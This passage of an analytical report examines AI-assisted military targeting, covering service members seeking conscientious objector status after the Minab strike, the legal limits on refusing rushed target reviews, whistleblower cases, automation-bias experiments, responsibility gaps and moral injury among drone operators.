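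| The center's new clients | About 50 a year | More than 80 in March | Lonsdorf and Bowman |
| The same, by May | | More than 100 | Mann-Shafir |
| The same, by late August | | About 140 | Raw Story |
| Hotline inquiries | 200 to 250 a month | 429 in March, 440 in April | The War Horse; Raw Story |
| People preparing applications with Quaker House | 5 to 10 at a time | About 30 | Raw Story |

If the center counted clients the same way throughout, most of the surge came in the first month. The center would have added about 60 clients over the next five months, or 12 a month, still three times the normal rate.

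These numbers are small for an active force of more than 1.3 million. Prysner said he was not describing a "mass uprising". He also argued that few service members have heard of the center, so its clients are probably a fraction of those who want to leave.

The number of calls doesn't show how many people applied. Lonsdorf and Bowman found no hard current data on applications in April, and experts told them that people then trying to leave would not appear in official figures for months or even years. The Pentagon told them it had "zero retention concerns", which could be true even if the counsellors are right, because a few hundred objectors would barely affect a retention rate.

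The US military processed an average of 187 applications for conscientious objector status a year from 1988 to 1990 and approved over 80 percent, according to *Conscientious Objectors*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In 1991, during the Gulf War, it processed 447 and approved about 61 percent. GAO counted 425 applications in total from 2002 to 2006, of which the military approved 53 percent. The Army told The War Horse that it granted five applications and denied one in 2024. Official counts for 2005 differ. The Army's figure is 74, while GAO's numbers for the active Army, Reserve and National Guard add up to 49, possibly because the two used different years or definitions.

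Both groups say that Minab comes up more than anything else. Prysner called it the most common "breaking point" for people who decided to apply, and his colleague Bill Galvin said that nearly all callers mentioned it. But callers who mention the school are not necessarily leaving because of it. One member of the Ohio Air National Guard had had doubts for months and called the hotline the day after the war began. The deaths of three airmen from his base in a refuelling accident made him feel that he could not wait any longer.

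The counsellors are not neutral. Prysner, who served in Iraq, co-founded an antiwar group of veterans and serving troops. Churches founded the center in 1940 to help objectors. Prysner said callers had told him they were scared of killing in the war, but none had said they were scared of dying in it. Many surely mean this, but people who want to qualify as objectors also have a reason to say so. Still, two organisations report a sharp rise, and their longest-serving counsellors say they have seen nothing like it, even during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

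The counsellors' list of reasons includes the school, Gaza, fear of illegal orders and the use of troops in American cities, but not AI. The closest to a dispute over targeting is Raw Story's account of a service member who objected to bombing civilian bridges that superiors had called "dual-use", meaning that they served both military and civilian purposes. "The lawyers will find a way to say that it is okay," the service member said. Someone who leaves over Minab is objecting to a strike in which AI's part is still disputed.

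### Can an analyst refuse to rush?

Suppose an American analyst has orders to review 100 targets in a ten-hour shift, or six minutes each. She thinks a proper check takes half an hour. Because the law of war requires all feasible precautions to protect civilians, she concludes that the reviews are too short to be lawful.

She might first consider refusing the order. American lawyers often speak of a duty to disobey unlawful orders, as Cohn does in an analysis for a military law group. But according to Lawfare, military law has no exact definition of an unlawful order, and no rule makes obeying one a crime in itself, though a soldier can be guilty of the crime the order leads to. War on the Rocks gives the example of Lieutenant William Calley, who claimed he had orders to kill the villagers he massacred in Vietnam. The court answered that any such order was so "palpably illegal" that even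 the most ignorant person in the Army would have known it.

Israel's similar test comes from the trial of border policemen who shot nearly 50 Arab villagers in Kafr Qasim in 1956. Most of the villagers were returning from work and did not know about a new curfew. A military appeals court described a manifestly illegal order as one whose illegality is "obvious and shocking to the conscience". In Verfassungsblog (2025), Israeli legal scholars apply this test to a plan to concentrate Gaza's population in one area and encourage people to emigrate.

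An order to work faster is very different from these cases. A column in the Deccan Herald points out that shooting a prisoner is unambiguously illegal, but bombing a house thought to contain insurgents is not. The analyst's commander could say that the war allows only six minutes, and that others will check the targets after her.

Her difficulty is also statistical. If two of the 100 targets are mistakes and she does not know which, any file she refuses to approve has a 98 percent chance of being correct. She objects to the error rate across the whole shift, but a court-martial would look at the order she disobeyed.

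She would have a much stronger case for refusing if she noticed a playground in one of the files. Nobody can lawfully order her to help attack a building that everyone involved knows is a working school. But the less time she has for each file, the less likely she is to notice such evidence.

Service members bear most of the risk of misjudging whether an order is lawful. The Pentagon says they must treat orders as lawful unless shown otherwise, and the Manual for Courts-Martial says that conscience does not excuse disobeying a lawful one. The Orders Project (2025), which puts troops in touch with lawyers, warns that they can also be disciplined for obeying an order that later proves unlawful. In ABC News' *Can military members refuse orders?*, the law professor Rachel VanLandingham advises anyone in doubt to ask a military lawyer. She says that those who still think the order is unlawful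 can disobey "and see what happens".

An ethical objection fits the analyst's case better than a legal one, but protects her less. Braver (2026), in *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, argues that an officer's professional code contradicts itself when an order is lawful but unethical. The code requires officers to obey lawful orders, so that civilians keep control of the military, but also to disobey unethical ones. An officer who reasonably believes that approving targets at this speed breaches professional standards could still lose at trial.

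### Why conscientious objection does not fit

Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *Conscientious Objectors* (2017), an applicant must have a firm and sincere objection to "participation in war in any form" on moral, ethical or religious grounds. The U.S. Navy specifies that the objection must be to all wars, not a specific one. The Supreme Court took the same view in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), a case about men who objected only to the Vietnam War.

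This excludes the analyst if she would be content to work in a slower targeting cell. It may also exclude many of the people who called the hotline in 2026. Steve Woolford of Quaker House said many callers were not pacifists and were willing to defend the country, but distrusted how the government was using the military. He tries to talk them through other options, such as medical separation or reassignment.

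An objection can broaden over time, though. Joy Metzler, an Air Force officer, told The War Horse that hers began with American support for Israel's bombing of Gaza and grew until she could not support the military in any capacity. The Air Force discharged her in April 2025, after an eight-month process. The rules allow for such a change, since applicants have to explain how their beliefs developed, and their opinions about foreign policy do not disqualify them. An analyst whose beliefs changed in the same way after a bad strike could qualify, but only if those beliefs were sincere.

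She would also have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence". Applicants may ask for discharge or non-combatant duties. A chaplain interviews each applicant and reports on their sincerity, so the conversation is not confidential. A mental health professional evaluates them, and an officer from outside their chain of command then holds a hearing. Their service's headquarters makes the final decision.

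Lonsdorf and Bowman write that the military must immediately remove applicants from duties they object to, and Galvin knew of several who had avoided deployment this way. Prysner was less confident, describing removal as something "we can fight for". Successful applicants may also owe money for their education. Metzler owes more than $150,000 for hers at the Air Force Academy, and a legal adviser to the hotline said that a West Point graduate could owe around $200,000.

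Israel has conscription, and a military committee can recommend exemptions for pacifists. The Supreme Court has refused to extend these exemptions to selective objectors. In *Zonschein v. Judge-Advocate General* (2002), it rejected a petition from reservists who were willing to serve, but not in the occupied territories. The 43 signers of the 2014 letter took nearly the same position. Someone who would work on any target except those that Lavender proposed would be asking for an even narrower exemption.

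Even a successful application would not lengthen anyone's reviews. The objector leaves, and somebody else gets the 100 files.

### Reporting the problem instead

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988 suits the analyst best. It bars the military from punishing service members for lawful communications with a member of Congress or an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct. It also protects reports to certain others, including superiors, about what the service member reasonably believes is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to public safety. The analyst does not have to prove that the reviews are illegal or pick out one bad target, and she can describe the pattern across the whole shift.

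The law protects her report but does not allow her to stop work. While an inspector general considers the complaint, she has to keep approving targets every six minutes. If her superiors retaliate with a poor evaluation or a dull new posting, she can complain about that too, but investigators will want evidence that her report was the reason, and commanders can usually give a different one.

The inspector general may also see no wrongdoing to investigate. If senior commanders approved the pace, the complaint can look like a disagreement over policy.

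Because targeting files are classified, she can show them only to people authorised to see them, and the Act does not cover leaks to journalists. Contractors and civilian employees come under different laws, so three people at neighbouring desks could have different protections for reporting the same thing.

In Israel, members of Unit 8200 have what the unit calls a "personal duty to report" their concerns to superiors. One of the 2014 signers thought commanders sometimes used this duty just to protect themselves from blame.

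### Dean Korsak and the strike at Baghuz

Dean Korsak used nearly every official channel available to him to report an American airstrike in Syria. In March 2019 he was an Air Force lawyer at the American air operations centre in Qatar. On 18 March an American jet bombed a crowd near Baghuz, where the Islamic State was making its last stand. Officers watching a drone's video feed thought they had just seen a strike on women and children. Korsak later compared autonomous weapons to landmines in Task & Purpose.

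In November 2021, The New York Times reconstructed what followed. Korsak ordered the units involved to preserve their video and told his superiors the strike might be a war crime that regulations required them to investigate. When they did not open an inquiry, he went to the Air Force's criminal investigators and then to the Pentagon's inspector general. He eventually wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee, saying he was putting himself at great risk of retaliation.

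Korsak alleged, among other things, that senior officers had systematically bypassed the normal procedure for planned strikes. A special operations unit could call in a strike quickly by saying that it was acting in self-defence, so fewer people checked the target first. The analyst with six minutes per file has a similar worry, but she has only a strong suspicion that something like this will happen, while Korsak could report a specific strike that had killed dozens of people, with a date, a place and a video.

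After the newspaper published its account, the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a four-star general to review the case. The general concluded in 2022 that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians and had not broken the law of war. The review criticised the military's handling of the reports but recommended no punishment. Gene Tate, who had worked on the case for the inspector general and complained about the lack of action, said he lost his job as a result.

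Korsak did not get the finding he wanted, but he helped force an official account of a strike the military had barely acknowledged. The case and the Kabul strike of August 2021 also added to the pressure for the reforms that produced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff Hegseth later cut.

### Daniel Hale and the drone documents

Daniel Hale's work was closer to that of the Israeli officers who described Lavender. As an Air Force intelligence analyst in Afghanistan in 2012, he helped locate people for drone strikes by tracking their mobile phones. He left the service in 2013 and became a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, where he printed classified documents and gave them to a reporter. The Intercept published many of them in 2015 as *The Drone Papers*.

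The public got to see the military's own figures, which anonymous testimony can rarely provide. During one five-month period of a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, nearly 90 percent of the people killed in airstrikes were not the intended targets. The military counted unidentified dead as enemies unless evidence later showed otherwise.

Hale had no legal protection for giving classified documents to the press. Whistleblower laws do not cover it, and courts do not let defendants in such cases argue that the public needed to know. He pleaded guilty in 2021 to one charge under the Espionage Act, and a judge sentenced him to 45 months in prison.

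The judge told Hale that he could have been a whistleblower without taking the documents. By then, Korsak had been reporting through official channels for two years, and the Pentagon did not order its high-level review until his story reached a newspaper.

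## How much judgement and responsibility is left to the person who approves?

Militaries that use AI to find targets usually answer critics by pointing out that a person approves every strike. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

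Whether human approval is enough depends on the approver's time, information and freedom to object. An officer can exercise judgement when given an hour, the original intelligence and a commander who welcomes doubts. One Israeli officer described having 20 seconds per target, which leaves time for little more than signing off.

### What a real review needs

If software flags a house as a weapons store, the officer who has to approve it as a target needs time to look at the evidence and access to information the software did not use. If the software flagged the house because an old database lists it as military, checking the same database will only repeat the error. People reviewed the Minab school several times, apparently starting from the same faulty entry each time.

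The person who approves also has to understand the recommendation. If a house is given a score of 80, that might mean that 80 percent of houses with that score hold weapons, or that the house scored higher than 80 percent of the others. If one house in 100 holds weapons, then under the second meaning at most one in 20 of the houses scoring above 80 would hold any.

Finally, the person who approves targets must be free to reject them. She has little freedom to do so if she has a daily quota, or if her superior asks about every rejection but never about an approval. This freedom is narrower than the right to refuse an order or leave the service, since rejecting bad targets is part of her job.

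More of one of these does not make up for a lack of another. An extra hour, for example, is of little use to an officer who can see only the software's own data.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note on the law of targeting, doubts the common assumption that human oversight will keep errors in decision-support software from being critical. One reason is that militaries now use such software to select and even nominate targets. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a person at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. Focusing on that person also distracts from earlier stages, such as preparing the data, where many errors begin.

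### Counting the mistakes that get through

A simple formula gives the number of bad targets that a cell approves:

mistaken approvals = targets × the system's error rate × the share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the 100 errors, they approve 50 wrong targets, and if they catch one in twenty, they approve 95. These numbers, like the others in the table, are hypothetical.

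| Targets | Error rate | Share of errors missed | Mistaken approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 95% | 95 |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 100% | 50 |

A cell that misses 50 percent of errors when it reviews 100 targets would have to miss only 5 percent when it reviews 1,000 to keep the number of mistakes the same. Its reviewers would have to be far more careful, probably with less time for each file.

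The last row shows why a more accurate system may help less than expected. People tend to check reliable machines less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. If developers halve the error rate and reviewers stop catching errors as a result, the cell still approves 50 bad targets.

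Adding reviewers helps only if they check in different ways. If two people each catch half the errors independently, 25 out of 100 errors get through. But if both consult the same outdated database, the second may catch nothing that the first missed, and 50 could get through. The three approvals the IDF describes could therefore be a strong safeguard or a weak one, depending on what the second and third people look at.

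An auditor could also use the formula to check a cell from its records. If tests show that 10 percent of a system's proposals are wrong and reviewers reject only 1 percent of all proposals, the reviewers can have caught at most a tenth of the errors. Neither Israel nor the United States appears to have published both the error rate and the rejection rate for any of its systems.

The formula leaves out the good targets that reviewers wrongly reject. An officer who rejected every target would approve no bad ones, but she would be no use to her commander. A fair test of reviewers therefore has to count both the bad targets they approve and the good ones they reject.

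### Will people change a decision to kill because a robot disagrees?

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments, one with 135 people and an online one with 423. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which it had been. After a robot gave its opinion, they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

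The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes, but not that its opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. Their initial answers in the first experiment were right 72 percent of the time, but accuracy fell to 54 percent when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65 to 41 percent.

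The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their answer 68 percent of the time in response to a talking humanoid and 65 percent of the time in response to a machine that only displayed its verdict in a text box. This makes the result relevant to targeting software, which does not have a face.

"Overtrust" may be slightly unfair to these people. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to listen to a partner who seems more capable. They mistakenly thought the robot was capable, and they got no feedback that could have corrected them. Israeli officers similarly lacked feedback when the army stopped checking whom its strikes on junior militants had killed.

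*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes an older, much larger experiment on people's willingness to follow advice. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

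People who knew very little about AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with some background in AI and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with some background know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits. If so, a short introductory course for targeting staff could do more harm than good.

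That conclusion needs some caution. The researchers did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. Very few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right.

### Are soldiers better at this than civilians?

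Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9 percent of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right, so they understate how often bad advice swayed people. For bad advice alone, the researchers' model estimated the rate at about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians. These figures also leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice, and a targeting cell would have to count those errors as missed.

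The cadets may have relied on the AI less because they were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. The difference in reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

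Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, and conclude that people wrongly distrust AI much more often than they wrongly trust it. That figure is probably far too high. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, with a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, so we would expect about 524 trials with advice. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. In those trials, a cadet who was right the first time and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

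Wrongly distrusting a system can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that information under extreme stress.

In Australia, AI labels made no detectable difference to whether officer cadets chose correctly between shooting and holding fire. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets filmed scenes in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The cadets played a gunner who could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of these labels were wrong.

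In one set of clips, the cadets were much less likely to choose correctly when the stranger carried a camera rather than a rifle, but neither correct nor wrong labels affected their accuracy. The researchers had told them that the labels could be inaccurate, so the cadets may have ignored them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

The main difference between these cadets and Holbrook's participants may be that the cadets could check. The Australian cadets could see the stranger, and the West Point cadets had a guide to the aircraft's features, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol. The experiments differ in other ways, so this is a guess, but it fits the idea that independent information is essential. An analyst watching live video of a truck is in roughly the same position as the Australian cadets, while one who sees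 only a name and a score is closer to Holbrook's participants.

### Do people feel less responsible when AI advises them?

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues put 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy in the role of a drone pilot. In some scenarios, an attack was clearly right or clearly wrong. In others, it would kill enemies but endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without AI advice, and then rated how responsible they felt on a scale from −100 to 100.

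The average rating was 75 without AI and 69 with it. Time pressure had a smaller effect, lowering the average from 73 to 71. These differences are statistically significant but small on a 200-point scale, and the participants still felt largely responsible.

Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and change their decisions, but the only effect on decisions they report came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the scenarios that clearly favoured attacking, 2 percent of those that clearly favoured not attacking, and 60 percent of the dilemmas. The study is evidence that AI advice slightly weakens people's feeling of responsibility, but not that it leads them to kill more often.

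Better evidence about time pressure comes from two civilian experiments. In one, people screening luggage agreed with many incorrect recommendations when they had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray. In the other, people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions noticed fewer of the software's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide instead of 25.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether any of this is specific to machines, because it compared robot and human advisers. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in a war. Their adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and then recommended the opposite.

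After the first recommendation, 49 percent of the cadets advised by a robot and 48 percent of those advised by a human changed their answer. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and about half of the 30 ended up back at their original choice. No group answered the question again without advice, so some cadets may just have been reconsidering. But if they were deferring, they deferred to a person as readily as to a robot. A junior officer who accepts a bad target without checking it has the same problem whether it came from a colleague or from Lavender.

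### What a laboratory task cannot show about war

Nobody could die in these experiments, and participants had no quota, no superior waiting for an answer and no friends killed two days earlier. Many answered only ten or twelve questions, while an analyst may be on her hundredth file of the shift. Real stakes might make her more careful, and Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their answer when they had first identified civilians. But exhaustion and anger could easily make her less careful.

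The advice in several of the experiments was also wrong much more often than a military would accept. Users have many chances to notice errors when a system is wrong half the time, but an analyst whose system is wrong once in 50 cases may approve targets for hours without seeing an error, which makes it hard to stay alert.

Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their task could detect people following a bad recommendation, but not people failing to act because the system had raised no alarm. The reported overreliance on Maven before the Minab strike was of the second kind.

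Most of the military participants were cadets, and none of these studies tested experienced targeting staff. Putting Holbrook's 58 percent or the West Point cadets' 8 percent into the formula would therefore not give a valid estimate of the mistakes in a real campaign.

Militaries could measure how often reviewers catch errors by slipping files with known errors into the ordinary queue. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by inserting images of weapons into their X-ray displays. Commanders could use the results to judge how much faster a targeting cell could work before it missed too many errors.

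### Moral deskilling

Some critics worry more about how years of this work affect people's judgement than about any single strike. Dobos and colleagues draw on the philosopher Shannon Vallor's idea of moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through disuse. They compare such judgement to a muscle that wastes away without exercise, and add that soldiers will eventually face choices for which the software offers no guidance, including after they leave the military.

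*Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026), written by two instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff School, argues that relying on software can keep officers from developing judgement. It starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by making decisions and reflecting on them. An officer who has studied hundreds of buildings may learn to notice that the trucks outside a supposed arms depot arrive only at mealtimes. If she habitually accepts the software's answer, she practises accepting answers instead of making those judgements herself. Ringquist and Thompson think this can happen even when the software is more accurate than she is, so a better model would not solve the problem.

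The share of errors that reviewers miss may rise over the years. A military might not notice this until the software encountered a situation unlike its training data, as Maven did with tanks in the snow, and needed human help.

So far this argument is mostly theoretical. Tossell's cadets worked with their advisers for three months, but the study measured the advisers' influence, not loss of skill. People lose practical skills when machines take over a task, but moral judgement may not fade in the same way, since officers also exercise it outside the targeting cell. A military could test this by regularly giving staff difficult files to decide without AI and checking whether their decisions got worse.

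There is also a good case that software can improve ethical choices. Dobos and colleagues describe the optimistic view that better identification will reduce mistaken attacks on civilians and faster analysis will help troops stay within the law when a battle speeds up. Analysts who used to spend hours copying intelligence between spreadsheets were not getting much practice at moral judgement either. If software did the copying, they could spend those hours on the hardest cases.

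Commanders decide whether the people who approve targets get more time to consider each one. The Army corps that used Maven to match the work of 2,000 people with about 20 used the gain mainly to do the same work with fewer people. A different commander might have kept 200 people, still a tenth of 2,000, and given each target ten times as much attention as the team of 20 could.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest designing systems so that people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or see it only when they ask for it. Similar measures reduced overreliance in an experiment about planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's own participants had as much time as they liked to commit to an answer, and most still changed it when the robot disagreed. Asking people to think first is therefore probably not enough when they have nothing to check the advice against.

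Kahn and colleagues cite research supporting designs that prompt users to verify the output independently. According to that research, an explanation that is hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the house in the earlier example, a recent photograph next to the database label would probably help more than a page explaining the score.

### What the law asks of a commander

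Under the law of war, people have duties well before an attack gets final approval. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaty on the subject, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither Israel nor the United States has joined the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions.

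Weighing civilian harm against military advantage makes sense only after people have taken the precautions and some harm still seems unavoidable, so a low estimate of civilian deaths does not excuse anyone from checking that the house is a weapons store.

Lawyers judge a commander's weighing of civilian harm against military advantage by the "reasonable commander" standard, which asks what a competent commander, acting in good faith, would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who relied on a well-tested system and recent intelligence may therefore have acted lawfully even if the strike killed a family, but one who ignored information that was easy to get is much harder to defend.

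Commanders are supposed to consider each attack in context, but Dorsey worries that software will encourage them to decide by arithmetic, such as by checking whether the expected deaths fall below a cutoff. Commanders can adopt such a cutoff without AI, as Israeli commanders did, but software makes it easier to apply one without anyone thinking about the particular house.

AI could also make the standard stricter, because it changes what is feasible. If a program can compare a thousand buildings with recent satellite images overnight, a commander can no longer say there was no time to look. A reasonable commander would presumably use the program and act on the results.

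### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

A responsibility gap exists when a machine contributes to a harm and no person seems fully answerable for it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, a philosophical paper, explains how this can happen without anyone intending harm. The programmers know what the machine cannot do, but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it properly. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the machine, so no single person both understands its limits and knows that they will have to answer for what it does.

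The paper is about autonomous weapons, but parts of the Minab case look similar. Palantir disclaimed responsibility for spotting bad data, while some staff reportedly counted on its software to do so. The argument for a gap in responsibility is weaker for senior officers. They were in charge, and they understood the relevant limit because they had reportedly seen warnings that the data was old.

Bode thinks that people and AI systems share agency, meaning the capacity to make choices and act, and that this shared agency arises from their interaction. On this view, it would be a mistake to ask how much of a decision the human made and how much the machine made. That seems right as a description of influence, since an analyst who starts from a list of suspicious houses will look at different houses from one who starts with a map. But it does not follow that the software shares the blame, because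 people decided what it would look for, and it cannot explain itself to a victim's family or resign.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a targeting cell, this person could be the officer who spent six minutes on the house. Her name is on the approval, so an investigation can end with her and leave the database, the staffing and the pace of work unchanged.

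*Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* considers a hypothetical drone that is clearing a room and decides in a split second that someone inside is a combatant. The paper argues that it would be unfair to hold the team's commander fully responsible, because the commander cannot reliably step in that fast. It proposes that institutions carry part of the responsibility. An institution can pay compensation and change its procedures, but spreading responsibility widely can also leave everyone feeling blameless, as N. said of the pilots and intelligence staff she served with in Unit 8200.

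People can also defer to a system partly to protect themselves from guilt if things go wrong, which Dobos and colleagues describe as "moral buffering". The lower ratings in the Belgian experiment are at least consistent with this.

Approvers have tended to avoid blame in recent American cases, although the fear that they will absorb it like a crumple zone is reasonable. The review of the Baghuz strike recommended no punishment for anyone, and the Pentagon has not named the person who approved the strike on Minab. A military that wants to avoid a scandal may prefer to blame nobody, even though the approver is easy to blame in theory.

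### When the commander set the pace

Suppose a commander orders a cell to process 1,000 targets a day with a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time. She gives the cell enough staff to spend six minutes on each target, and she has seen a test in which reviews of that length caught one error in twenty. She should expect the system to make about 100 errors a day and the reviewers to catch about five, leaving about 95 mistaken approvals. She chose the conditions that produce these mistakes, even though she cannot know which approvals will be wrong.

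There seems to be no responsibility gap here, because several people can share the blame without reducing the total. The commander is responsible for the pace and for the mistakes she could foresee. An analyst who overlooks a playground in an image is responsible for that, though less so at the end of a ten-hour shift. If the developers hid bad test results, they share the responsibility.

Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is a decision by senior officers and not an operator's automation bias. They think reports that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attribute the results to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. The evidence on review times is more mixed, but officers did choose the confidence threshold. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents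 in 2003 in which the American Patriot missile system killed three people. An automated aid had made an error, but the units also had an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings.

The commander has a reasonable defence. Every large campaign involves mistakes, even when people pick every target by hand, and the law does not forbid her to fight just because she expects some. Moving more slowly could also give the enemy time to kill her troops or other civilians. Foreseeing 95 mistakes therefore does not prove that she did anything wrong.

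Failing to take a precaution counts against her if she could reasonably have taken it. She could have doubled the staff, or kept the quick review for targets that could not wait. If she did neither, she cannot argue that there was no time for better checks, because she decided how much time there would be. If her own superiors imposed the pace, the same argument applies to them.

Nobody may be responsible for a failure that nobody had good reason to expect. A system might do well in fair tests and then fail in a new city where people use their phones differently. For the first few days, that could be a blameless accident. After that, somebody should be comparing the system's predictions with what the strikes hit. A commander who stopped those checks to save time would be responsible for not knowing that the system was failing.

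Criminal liability is harder to establish, because a prosecutor would normally have to show what a particular person knew or intended about a particular attack. The commander knew that roughly 95 of the day's approvals would be wrong, but neither she nor the analyst knew that the approval for this house was one of them. A court might therefore convict neither of them, even though the commander's responsibility for the policy is fairly clear.

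## Are operators morally injured, and does AI make it more likely?

An analyst who approves a mistaken strike may blame herself for it even if no court would convict her. Nobody appears to have published a study of moral injury among people who work with AI targeting systems. The closest evidence comes from drone crews and the analysts who watch their video. They too help kill people from a safe distance, using information that may be wrong. Some of them have clearly suffered for it, but researchers do not know how many and can only guess at what AI will change.

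### What former drone operators describe

Brandon Bryant was a sensor operator in the US Air Force, the crew member who aims a drone's camera and guides its missiles by laser. In interviews with Der Spiegel and GQ in 2012 and 2013, he described watching a man in Afghanistan bleed to death on an infrared screen until the body was the same colour as the ground. On another mission, he saw a small figure run round the corner of a building just before the missile hit. He and the pilot thought it was a child and asked in a chat window. Someone they did not know replied that it was a dog.

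The second story is closer to the work of a targeting cell. Bryant had a doubt, a stranger with more authority dismissed it, and he had no way to check.

Heather Linebaugh, a former Air Force imagery analyst, wrote in the Guardian in 2013 that the video she analyzed was often too poor to tell a weapon from a shovel. She and her colleagues constantly wondered whether they had helped to kill the wrong people. Her distress came partly from never finding out, and targeting staff may often not find out either.

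In November 2015 Bryant and three other former airmen wrote an open letter to President Obama and two senior officials. They said that drone strikes were killing innocent civilians and helping the Islamic State recruit, and that guilt over their part had left all four of them with PTSD. One of them, Cian Westmoreland, was a technician who had helped build a communications relay in Afghanistan. An evaluation credited him with assisting in more than 200 enemy kills. He had never chosen a target or fired a missile, so even people whose work is far removed from a strike can apparently feel guilty about it. Daniel Hale, who leaked the drone documents, described similar guilt to the judge who sentenced him.

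These people opposed the drone programme and chose to speak, so they are not a fair sample of the thousands who worked in it. Their accounts are good evidence that this work can cause lasting guilt, but not evidence of how often it does.

### Surveys and medical records

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of all 709 Air Force drone pilots who served between 2003 and 2011 with those of 5,256 pilots of conventional aircraft. They found no significant difference in 12 mental health outcomes, including PTSD, depression and anxiety, according to Psychiatric News' *Pilots show similar mental health* (2013). Before adjustment, the drone pilots had 60 percent more problems, according to UAS Vision's *UAS Pilots Have Same Mental Health Rates as Jet Pilots*. The gap was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental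 health problems. If flying drones caused some of those earlier problems, adjusting for them would have hidden part of the effect.

In Air Force records up to June 2019, which cover 2,687 drone pilots, drone pilots had 56 percent fewer mental health and behavioural diagnoses than airmen in other jobs, after adjustment. Conventional pilots had 69 percent fewer, so the rate among drone pilots was about 1.4 times that of conventional pilots.

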